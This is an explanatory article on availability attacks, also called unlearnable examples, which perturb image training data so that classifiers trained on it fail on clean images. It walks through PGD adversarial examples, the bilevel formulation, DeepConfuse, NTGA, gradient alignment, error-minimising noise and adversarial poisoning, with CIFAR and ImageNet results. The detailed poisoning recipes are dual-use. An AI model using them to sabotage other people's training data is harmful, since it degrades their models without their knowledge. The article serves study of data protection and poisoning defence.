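# Adversarial Examples as Data Poisons: Availability Attacks and the Protection of Data from Unauthorised Training

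## Background: adversarial examples, data poisoning and the two parties

An availability attack makes small changes to training data so that any model trained on it performs badly on unaltered inputs. Altered images still look normal to a person. Security researchers first studied these attacks as a threat, but since about 2021 they have also proposed them as protection. Someone who publishes photographs can perturb them first, so that a company that scrapes them gains little from training on them. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that adversarial examples, which researchers had developed to fool models after training, are very effective as availability attacks.

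### Classifiers, losses and test sets

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". It receives a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. The label it returns also depends on a far larger set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ.

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, θ, to reduce its errors on a training set of correctly labelled images. The trainer chooses a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the classifier is about image x with label y. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is near zero when the classifier assigns almost all its confidence to the right label, and it grows as that confidence shrinks. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases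 slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient on the next batch of images, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

A low loss on the training set does not guarantee a useful model, since a network can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore test the model on pictures that were not used in training, called the test set, and measure the share it labels correctly. If nobody has tampered with those pictures, this share is called the clean test accuracy, and almost every claim about availability attacks relies on it.

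### Adversarial examples and how to make them

With the parameters fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. By changing the pixels in the directions that raise it, an attacker can often produce an image that looks the same but gets the wrong label. Such an image is an adversarial example, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines as an input very close to a correctly labelled original that the model puts in a different class.

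Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples. They note that a decade of new network designs has not removed the weakness, and that a perturbation computed on one model often fools another model that someone else trained independently. Protecting data this way depends on that transfer between models, because a person who publishes a photograph never sees the model that a stranger will later train on it.

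The standard recipe is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- x is the original image, y its correct label, and xᵗ the image after t steps.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, with the parameters θ of the finished model held fixed.
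- sgn keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and discards its size.
- α is the step size.
- 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. In most of this literature it contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a bound ε.
- Π is the projection: it moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest value inside it.

If a red value starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 3 on the 0–255 scale, it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. While its slope is positive, the first step takes it to 123 and the second to 126. A third step would take it to 129, which is out of range, so the projection puts it back at 128. The other 3,071 values in the image have also moved by then, which may have turned the red value's slope negative. In that case, the fourth step takes it down to 125. If the slope turns positive again, the fifth step returns it to 128. The program does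 this for all 3,072 values at once and recomputes the slopes before every step. The method counts as descent because increasing the loss decreases its negative.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε, using only the slope at the starting point. It would move the red value from 120 to 128 at once. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that later work found FGSM underestimates how badly a model can fail. The evidence for PGD is better. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, though their experiments cannot rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

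Putting a minus sign in front of α makes the update lower the loss instead of raising it. If a wrong label replaces y, the update pushes the image towards that wrong class. Keeping the correct label makes the image easier for the model to classify correctly, and one family of protective perturbations uses this effect.

### Three kinds of attack on training data

Adversarial examples target a model after training, whereas in data poisoning the attacker changes the data the model learns from. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the types of poisoning with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

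In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular stop sign as a speed limit. The classifier still labels nearly all other signs correctly, so its owner has little reason to suspect an attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner, to some training images. The trained classifier labels signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign carrying the trigger as a speed limit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data, since someone has to put the trigger on the sign.

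In an availability attack, the poisoned data shift the classifier's decision boundary so far that it misclassifies stop signs in general, not just one chosen sign or signs bearing a trigger. NIST therefore classes targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, and availability attacks as availability breakdowns, by analogy with attacks that make a computer service unusable.

An attacker can ruin a training set crudely, for example by swapping its labels. The attacks discussed below are clean-label attacks, which add small perturbations to the images but keep their correct labels. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains why these are hard to defend against. Having experts check the labels does not help, because the labels are right. Detecting and discarding the perturbed images wastes correctly labelled data, and if the attacker has perturbed the whole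 set, nothing remains to train on.

Experiments usually assume that last case. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) observes that existing availability attacks assume the attacker can perturb every training sample. Cinà and colleagues thought this assumption very demanding. People train models on data from many sources, and an outsider will seldom control a large share of it. They left it open whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice. The objection is a good one against a saboteur, but it has less force when the "attacker" owns the images and so controls all of them by default. Even an owner, however, cannot stop somebody from mixing them with pictures from elsewhere.

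### The protector and the trainer

The two parties are a protector, who perturbs images before releasing them, and a trainer, who collects the released images and trains a model on them without permission.

The papers name the two parties inconsistently. Fowl and colleagues call the party who perturbs the data the poisoner or attacker, and the party who trains on it the victim. Tao and colleagues also call the perturbing party the attacker, but they call the training party the defender. In *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the defender is the party who perturbs, and in the latter the attacker is the scraper. "Defence" can therefore mean the perturbation in one paper and the countermeasure against it in another. Zhang and colleagues use "protector" for the perturbing party, which removes part of the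 ambiguity.

The protector acts first and only once. In the setup Tao and colleagues describe, someone draws a clean dataset, one party perturbs some or all of its images within a fixed budget, and the other trains on the result. Huang and colleagues specify that the protector cannot modify the images after release or interfere with training. The trainer may do anything with the released images, including compressing them, filtering them or using an unusual training method. Zhang and colleagues argue that claims of protection most often fail because of this asymmetry, since a perturbation that works against an indifferent trainer may not work against one who knows about it and chooses a countermeasure.

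Fowl and colleagues assume that the protector does not know the trainer's network architecture, starting parameters or training routine, and so has to compute perturbations on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. Liu and colleagues assume that the trainer has the full perturbed dataset but neither the clean originals nor the perturbations.

The protector's share of the training data depends on who the protector is. Fowl and colleagues consider a social media company that could perturb all its users' pictures before showing them, partly to protect users' privacy and partly to keep the competitive advantage it gets from the data. Huang and colleagues consider individuals, who can perturb their own selfies but have no access to the rest of the training set. The company's position is much stronger, and most headline results in the literature correspond to it.

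The protector wants the trainer's model to have low accuracy on clean test data, so lower accuracy in these papers' tables is a better result for the protector. Perturbing an image does not stop anyone from copying it, but it is meant to remove the incentive, since there is little point in collecting images if models trained on them do not work. Formally, the protector seeks the perturbations that make the trainer's finished model as bad as possible. This places one optimisation problem inside another, because training the model is itself an optimisation problem.

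### The perturbation bound and the datasets

The protector also needs the pictures to stay usable. Huang and colleagues give the example of a selfie, which should still serve as a profile picture. Researchers express this requirement as the bound ε on the change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. The usual choice is 8/255. Software commonly rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so 8/255 means at most eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range. The red value of 120 in the example above had this same limit.

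Huang and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, citing earlier work on adversarial examples. The term is best read as a convention. Fowl and colleagues, who also test 4/255 and describe it as almost imperceptible, acknowledge a trade-off between how close the image stays to the original and how strong the poison is. Some methods limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest single change, so a comparison between papers has to start with the bound each one uses.

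Most of the experiments use three datasets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 is similar but has a hundred classes. ImageNet has over a million larger images in a thousand classes, and many papers use only a hundred of those classes to save computing time. Liu and colleagues still used these datasets in 2026. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, after training on unperturbed data.

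| Dataset | Classes | Random guessing | ResNet-18, clean training data | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 94.6% | Fowl and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 71.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | 1% | 66.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, all classes | 1,000 | 0.1% | 66.6% | Fowl and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, a protector hopes to lower the test accuracy of the trainer's model from about 94% to around 10%, the level of random guessing. If accuracy falls well below 10%, the model must have learned something that points to the wrong labels. Protection may also succeed at higher accuracies, since a trainer who could have had 94% from clean data has little use for a model at 60%. Liu and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criterion for when data count as unlearnable.

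### Names for the same idea

The literature has several names for perturbing a training set in this way. "Availability attack" comes from computer security, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats "untargeted" and "indiscriminate" attacks as the same thing. *Beyond Full Poisoning* reserves "indiscriminate poisoning" for attacks that may add new samples or perturb existing ones without limit. Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples", now the common name when the purpose is to protect data. Tao and colleagues use "delusive attacks", a term from earlier work. Liu and colleagues also list "perturbative availability poisons" and "generalization attacks" as names for unlearnable examples.

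Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish unlearnable datasets from availability attacks mainly by intent, which is protection in the first case and sabotage in the second. They also warn against confusing either with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model already trained on them.

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and Battista Biggio and colleagues poisoned support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, in 2012. Tao and colleagues credit Ji Feng and colleagues with first showing, in 2019, that small perturbations to correctly labelled images could poison deep networks. Huang and colleagues applied the method to protecting personal photographs in early 2021, and Fowl and colleagues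 used adversarial examples as poisons later that year.

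## The bilevel problem and its approximations

The protector chooses the perturbations, but they affect the finished model only through the trainer's training run. Fowl and colleagues write the resulting problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta^*(\delta),x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

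- δ is the whole set of perturbations, one δᵢ for each of the n training images.
- The right-hand part is the trainer's problem: find parameters that minimise the loss on the perturbed images, with their correct labels. θ*(δ) is the model that comes out.
- The left-hand part is the protector's problem: make that model's average loss as high as possible on 𝒟, the population of clean pictures from which the training images came.

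Both levels of the problem use the same loss function, but on different pictures. The trainer wants the model to work on clean pictures but has only perturbed ones to learn from. A good poison lets the training loss fall to near zero, as it would with clean data, while the loss on clean pictures stays high. The trainer therefore can't detect the poisoning from the training loss alone.

For CIFAR-10, δ contains 50,000 × 3,072 values, or about 154 million, and they all interact because one model learns from all of them. The protector also has to estimate the outer loss from a sample, since averaging over every possible clean image is impossible. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, set aside 15% of the training images for this. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, reuse the clean originals of the images they perturb.

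### Models simple enough to solve

For some models, the solution to the trainer's problem satisfies equations that an attacker can write down. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used this fact. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, while penalising examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. Training gives every example a weight. Examples on the correct side and beyond the margin get weight zero and do not affect the boundary, those exactly on the edge of the margin get an intermediate weight, and those that incur the penalty get the maximum.

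At the solution, each example on the edge of the margin satisfies an exact equation, and the total weights of the two classes are equal. If the attacker moves one training point slightly, the weights must shift so that these equations still hold. Differentiating the equations gives a small linear system for the rate at which each weight shifts. The attacker uses those rates to compute the gradient of the loss on held-out data with respect to the poisoned point's position, without retracing the training steps. The gradient is valid only while no example changes group, so Biggio and colleagues take small steps and recompute the solution after each one.

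They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. Adding a single poisoned point raised the error in their example runs from 2–5% to 15–20%. The point began as an image of one digit labelled as the other, and the attack then changed its shape. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

Only the inner problem has an exact solution here. The outer loss has many local maxima, and gradient ascent finds a nearby one, which may not be the highest. The attack also relies on a mislabelled image, so a protector who must keep the labels correct cannot use it.

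### A worked example with two classes

Tao and colleagues analyse a case in which the labels stay correct and the protector perturbs every example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one robust feature with mean y and d weak features with mean 0.01y, and every feature has random noise with standard deviation 1. One weak feature predicts the label correctly 50.4% of the time. Ten thousand weak features together predict it correctly 84.1% of the time, the same as the robust feature alone.

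The best classifier multiplies each feature by its mean, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. A trainer with plenty of perturbed data will do the same with the perturbed means. If μ is the list of clean means for class +1 and μ̂ is the list after perturbation, the accuracy on clean data is

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\hat\mu\rVert}\right)$$

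where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, here 1, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With clean data and d = 10,000, μ̂ equals μ, the fraction is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the accuracy is 92.1%.

Suppose the protector can shift each weak feature by at most 0.02. Pushing the weak features towards the wrong class changes their mean from 0.01 to −0.01. The numerator becomes 1 − 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0, and the accuracy is Φ(0), or 50%. Pushing them towards the correct class raises their mean to 0.03. The numerator is then 1 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 4, the denominator is √10 ≈ 3.16, and the accuracy is Φ(1.26), or 89.7%.

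| Weak features (d) | Clean training data | Pushed towards the wrong class | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 40,000 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 98.4% |

With 40,000 weak features, the reversed weak features the classifier has learned from outweigh the robust feature by four to one, and it gets nine in ten clean examples wrong. Strengthening the weak features does much less harm because the classifier gives them too much weight but still uses them in the right direction. Accuracy after strengthening is lowest at about 1,100 weak features, where it is 82.7%, compared with 85.4% with clean data. Tao and colleagues prove that the order in the table (clean best, strengthened next, reversed worst) holds for any number of weak features.

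Both shifts are feasible poisons, meaning they stay within the protector's budget. Tao and colleagues chose them for mathematical convenience and did not prove them optimal. Within the same budget, the protector can also lower the mean of the robust feature from 1 to 0.98, which reduces accuracy at d = 10,000 from 50% to 49.4%. A feasible poison gives only a lower bound on the damage a protector can do.

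### Why deep networks are harder

The formula in this example replaces the whole training run, and no such formula exists for an ordinary deep network. Yuan and Wu explain that replacing the inner problem with its equations works when the loss is convex in the parameters, because every point that satisfies the equations is then a global minimum. The loss of a deep network is not convex. Many parameter settings fit the training images almost perfectly, and they can behave differently on clean pictures. The setting that training reaches depends on the starting parameters and the order of the batches, which the protector does not know.

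The direct alternative is to simulate the training and differentiate through it. Write the loss on the perturbed batch at step t as Lₜ and the trainer's learning rate as η. Each update is then θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇θLₜ, and the effect of the perturbations on the parameters accumulates as

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta}=\left(I-\eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta}L_t\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\nabla_{\theta}L_t$$

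The last term is the direct effect of the perturbations on the current update. The other term carries forward their effect on all earlier updates, and it contains the Hessian ∇²θLₜ, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Software can avoid writing this matrix out, but it still has to process every update in turn and store or recompute the parameters at each one. Tao and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes over the images in batches of 128, which is more than 57,000 updates. Differentiating through all of them gives the gradient for one step of the outer problem, so a few hundred outer steps would require training and differentiating through the whole run a few hundred times.

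Early approximations were not very effective. Fowl and colleagues report that Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the full training run with a few descent steps in 2017 and found the resulting attack ineffective against deep networks. According to Yuan and Wu, perturbations computed on convex models do not transfer to deep networks either. TensorClog, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2019, dropped the outer objective and tried to make the trainer's gradients vanish, but it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 84%.

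### DeepConfuse: differentiating through one step

Feng and colleagues train a second neural network, the generator, to produce the perturbations. It takes a clean image and returns a perturbation of the same size. Its last layer applies ε·tanh to every value, which keeps the perturbation within the bound of ±ε. The protector then optimises the generator's parameters, ξ, instead of millions of separate pixel values.

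The two networks could in principle take turns, but Feng and colleagues found that simple alternation does not converge. Their method, DeepConfuse, separates the turns:

1. Start a fresh classifier with random parameters.
2. Train it on perturbed images while keeping the generator fixed, and record the classifier's parameters and the batch at every step.
3. Go back through the record. At each saved point, take one imaginary training step on the perturbed batch to get parameters θ′.
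4. Measure the loss of θ′ on the clean batch, and change ξ in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat with a new classifier, 500 times in all.

The fourth step differentiates through a single update, so the generator learns how its perturbations affect the next training step but not the thousands after it. Recording the whole trajectory at least trains the generator against classifiers from every stage of training. A variant saves memory by updating a copy of the generator while the classifier trains, instead of recording the trajectory.

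On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. The reversed features in the two-class example similarly take accuracy below 50%. But the perturbation bound on MNIST was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or 76 steps out of 255, and perturbations of that size are easy to see. With a bound of 0.032, close to the usual 8/255, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 77.3% to 28.8% on a small network. On a two-class subset of ImageNet with a bound of 0.1, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to random guessing.

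The perturbations also harmed models very different from the one Feng and colleagues used to make them. On MNIST these included random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks. The main drawback is that the method is slow. Tao and colleagues measured 7,412 minutes for CIFAR-10, a little over five days. Almost all of this went into training the generator, which then needed less than half a minute to perturb the images.

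### NTGA: a formula for very wide networks

Yuan and Wu avoid simulating the training by choosing a surrogate whose training has a known outcome. The theory of neural tangent kernels describes how neural networks learn when their layers are extremely wide. In that limit, the average prediction of many randomly initialised networks, after training for time t with a squared-error loss, follows a formula:

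$$\bar f(X_m,t)=K_{mn}K_{nn}^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\right)Y_n$$

- Yₙ holds the labels of the n training images, and Xₘ is a set of m clean images kept aside.
- Kₙₙ is a table of similarity scores between every pair of training images. A function called the kernel, which depends on the type of network, computes the scores.
- Kₘₙ holds the scores between the clean images and the training images.
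- η is the learning rate, as before.

At t = 0 the bracket is zero and the networks have learned nothing. As t grows, the bracket approaches the identity matrix I, and the prediction becomes a combination of the training labels that gives more weight to the labels of more similar images. Because the trained parameters θ do not appear in the formula, the protector can perturb the training images, recompute the scores and directly differentiate the loss on the clean images, using the same kind of projected gradient steps that make adversarial examples. Yuan and Wu call this method the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) and use ten such steps.

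Perturbations from a convolutional version of this surrogate reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 33.3%, while DeepConfuse reduced it to 41.1%. Perturbations computed for endless training (t = ∞) reduced it only to 81.5%, because trainers usually stop long before the effect would appear.

The formula requires the inverse of Kₙₙ, which is too large to handle for a whole dataset, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks and solve each block separately. In another experiment with a fully connected surrogate, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 89.8% with one image per block to 80.3% with 100, 49.6% with 1,000 and 39.7% with 4,000. Perturbations work much better when the protector chooses them jointly, as in the full bilevel problem, than when a method treats images one by one.

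NTGA took about five hours for CIFAR-10, while Yuan and Wu report five to seven days for DeepConfuse. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real networks are far from that limit. In tests reported in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) found that several newer attacks protect data better than NTGA.

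### Gradient alignment: steering each training step

The gradient on the training images determines how a model's parameters change during training. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) try to choose perturbations that point this gradient in a harmful direction. They first train a network on clean data and define the harm with a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 4.6 when p is 0.99 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1, so lowering it reduces the probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss on the clean images is the target gradient, g_target.

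The protector then adjusts the perturbations to minimise

$$\mathcal{A}(\delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\,g_{\text{train}}(\delta)\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}(\delta)\rVert}$$

where g_train(δ) is the ordinary training gradient on the perturbed images. The expression is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. If they align, a trainer who takes a normal step to fit the perturbed images also takes a step towards misclassifying clean ones.

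The weakness is that the protector aligns the gradients only at the parameters of a network already trained on clean data. The trainer starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other settings, and the alignment only partly carries over to them. With the usual bound of 8/255, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 93.2% to 36.8% when Fowl and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with their own settings, but only to 55.3% with an independent, widely used training program. On the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 37.6%.

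The method suits a company that publishes pictures continuously, because the target gradient depends only on clean data and a fixed network. The company can compute the gradient in advance and perturb images as users upload them.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues use perturbations that make each image easier for the model, on the reasoning that a training step teaches the model little when the loss is already near zero. Their objective is

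$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The algorithm alternates between the two minimisations:

1. Train a randomly initialised surrogate for M steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Go through all the images and update each perturbation with T steps of PGD that lower the loss and never leave the bound.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. If it is below λ, stop; otherwise return to the first step with the same surrogate.

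For CIFAR-10, M is 10, T is 20 and λ is 0.01, so the process ends when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. Huang and colleagues also make a class-wise version, in which all images of a class share one perturbation. This version needs only one PGD step per image in each round and stops at an error of 0.1.

The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data and then on perturbed data.

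| Dataset | Separate perturbation for each image | One perturbation per class |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 96.0% → 8.2% | 96.0% → 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 19.9% | 95.0% → 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% → 14.8% | 70.5% → 4.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4% → 12.2% | 76.5% → 2.7% |

The ImageNet figures come from a bound of 16/255, twice the usual one. Their clean accuracies differ because Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the images for the version with separate perturbations. Perturbations made on a ResNet-18 also worked against other architectures, though a VGG-11 reached 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

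Making a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image took about 60% of the time needed to train one ordinary model, while making one for each class took about 10%. Class-wise noise is also usually stronger, but it is easier to expose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that anyone who obtains the perturbation from one image can subtract it from every other image of that class.

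### A min-min problem in place of a max-min one

Huang and colleagues call their min-min objective bilevel, but both of its optimisations lower the same loss on the same perturbed images. The objective does not include the loss on clean images, although the protector's stated aim is to raise that loss.

The difference matters in principle because minimising the min-min objective does not by itself protect the data. If the protector changes nothing, so that every δᵢ is zero, a deep network can still drive the loss on the clean training images close to zero. The unprotected dataset is therefore already a near-perfect solution of the min-min problem.

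The protection must therefore come from how the algorithm searches. Huang and colleagues note that the number of model steps has to be limited. With ten model updates between rounds, the surrogate has learned little from the pictures when the perturbation steps begin, so much of the reduction in loss comes from the perturbations. The surrogate then trains on those perturbations and relies on them more.

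A comparison by Tao and colleagues supports this explanation. They also computed perturbations that lower the loss, but against a fixed network already trained on clean data. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data still reached 61.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% for the alternating search of Huang and colleagues. The experiments differ in other details, so they do not isolate the cause, but the smaller drop in accuracy is consistent with the two-class example, where strengthening the weak features did little harm.

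In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues observe that most earlier methods place no constraint on how the surrogate performs on clean images. They put clean data back into the objective by adding a penalty that pushes the surrogate's predictions on clean images towards random guessing. This changed little under ordinary training. The ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.7% with their method and 13.2% with error-minimising noise, and error-minimising noise was slightly more effective on CIFAR-100. Their method also uses a different kind of surrogate, built to withstand adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

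### Does a closer approximation make a stronger poison?

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues compared three of these methods, each with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 8/255. The NTGA figure is only roughly comparable because it comes from Yuan and Wu's own experiments, though they used the same architecture, dataset and bound.

| Method | What replaces the full training run | Accuracy after training on the poison | Measured by |
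|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | The training gradient at one parameter setting | 53.7% | Fowl and colleagues |
| NTGA | A formula for infinitely wide networks | 33.3% | Yuan and Wu |
| DeepConfuse | One training step, at many recorded points | 31.1% | Fowl and colleagues |
| Error-minimising noise | Short bursts of training, with the clean loss left out | 19.9% | Fowl and colleagues |

The method that drops the stated objective does best, so a protector can obtain a strong poison without solving the bilevel problem. That problem may still be the right target, because the other three methods solve it only crudely and the block-size experiment suggests that solving it more fully helps. Yu and colleagues were struck that such different objectives all produced powerful attacks, and looked for a property the perturbations share. A fifth method removes the inner problem altogether by training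 the surrogate on clean data, keeping it fixed, and choosing perturbations that maximise its loss.

### The leader and the follower

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) models availability attacks as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. The protector leads by publishing perturbed images, and the trainer follows by fitting a model to them. At equilibrium, the trainer's model is the best response to the published data, and the protector has chosen the data whose best response performs worst on clean images.

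The game is not zero-sum, because the follower (the trainer) minimises loss on the perturbed images while the leader maximises loss on clean ones. Both can succeed at once, in which case the trainer sees a very low training loss but the model is useless on clean images.

The game also makes explicit the assumption that the trainer will respond with ordinary training. The leader can plan only against a particular response, so the formula does not account for countermeasures the trainer may choose.

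*Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) gives an algorithm for the game in which the leader trains a generator, as in DeepConfuse. The method replaces the inner problem with a constraint: the classifier's loss on the perturbed data must be no higher than the lowest loss any classifier could reach on that data. The BOME method can solve the resulting single problem using only first derivatives, which avoids Hessians. BOME also does not require the trainer's problem to have a unique solution, which is an advantage with deep networks. However, the lowest reachable loss is unknown, so the method has to estimate it.

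### Recent attempts at the full problem

Work from 2025 and 2026 follows the trainer's learning more closely in some respects. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) estimates the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer problem with respect to the protector's choices. It uses KFAC, which approximates the second derivatives of a network's loss with little compute, and so keeps curvature information that first-order methods such as BOME discard. One of its tests is the generator version of the unlearnable-example problem on CIFAR-10, where a substitute loss still replaces the loss on clean data while the generator trains.

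*When Priors Backfire* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. Its method, BAIT, approximates real training more closely than DeepConfuse by differentiating through several training steps instead of one, but its outer objective, which is to tie the perturbations to wrong labels, departs from the original goal.

Other recent work does not simulate the trainer. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) bases its objective on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a distribution, so it does not require guessing the trainer's network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, criticise some earlier schemes for their heuristic design, but their own method does not solve the bilevel problem either. It uses a group of pretrained models to optimise pixel and colour changes separately, so that the perturbations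 point to shifted labels.

Nobody can yet compute the best possible perturbations for a deep network, so researchers can only rank these poisons against one another by the accuracy of a model trained on them.

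## Making poisons from adversarial examples

The bilevel problem is hard because the trainer's finished model depends on the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues avoid this dependence with a method called adversarial poisoning. They train one ordinary model on clean data, craft adversarial examples against it as in a test-time attack, and release those examples as training data.

### The procedure

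On CIFAR-10 the protector works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, here a ResNet-18, on the clean images for 40 passes over the data, and then freeze its parameters.
2. Take a training image and add a small random perturbation as a starting point.
3. Run 250 steps of PGD against the frozen surrogate, with the usual bound of 8/255. Before each step, randomly alter the picture, for example by shifting or flipping it, and compute the gradient through that alteration back to the original pixels.
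4. Repeat the 250 steps from other random starting points and keep the best attempt.
5. Give the perturbed image its original, correct label and release it.

The third step includes random alterations because trainers usually flip and crop their images, a practice called data augmentation, and a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions might stop working when the image moves. The alterations help only a little. In a test with a slightly different optimiser, a ResNet-18 trained on the poison reached 6.2% accuracy when the protector had used augmentation and 7.0% when it had not. The restarts in the fourth step mainly add computation. According to *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), the original recipe runs the 250 steps eight times.

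PGD needs an objective, and Fowl and colleagues tried two. The untargeted version raises the surrogate's loss on the true label:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta_s,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here θₛ stands for the surrogate's frozen parameters. The class-targeted version lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta_s,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,g(y_i))$$

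The function g is a permutation of the classes that leaves none in place, so every class has its own wrong class. In the experiments, g maps each class to the one three places down the list, so in CIFAR-10 it maps cat to frog and frog to truck. A released cat picture carries a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify it as a frog, but its label is still "cat".

### What the method leaves out

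The goal of the bilevel problem is a high loss on clean images for a model trained on perturbed ones. Both objectives above instead use the loss on perturbed images for a model trained on clean ones. They do not involve the trainer's training run, so there is no need to work out how each perturbation changes the trained parameters.

Because θₛ never changes, each term of the sum contains only one image's perturbation, so the protector can also solve for each image separately. Fowl and colleagues processed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 images to save memory, which made no difference to the result. Error-minimising noise, by contrast, requires the whole set at once, because the surrogate keeps training on it between rounds. That would be awkward for a social media company, whose pictures arrive one after another.

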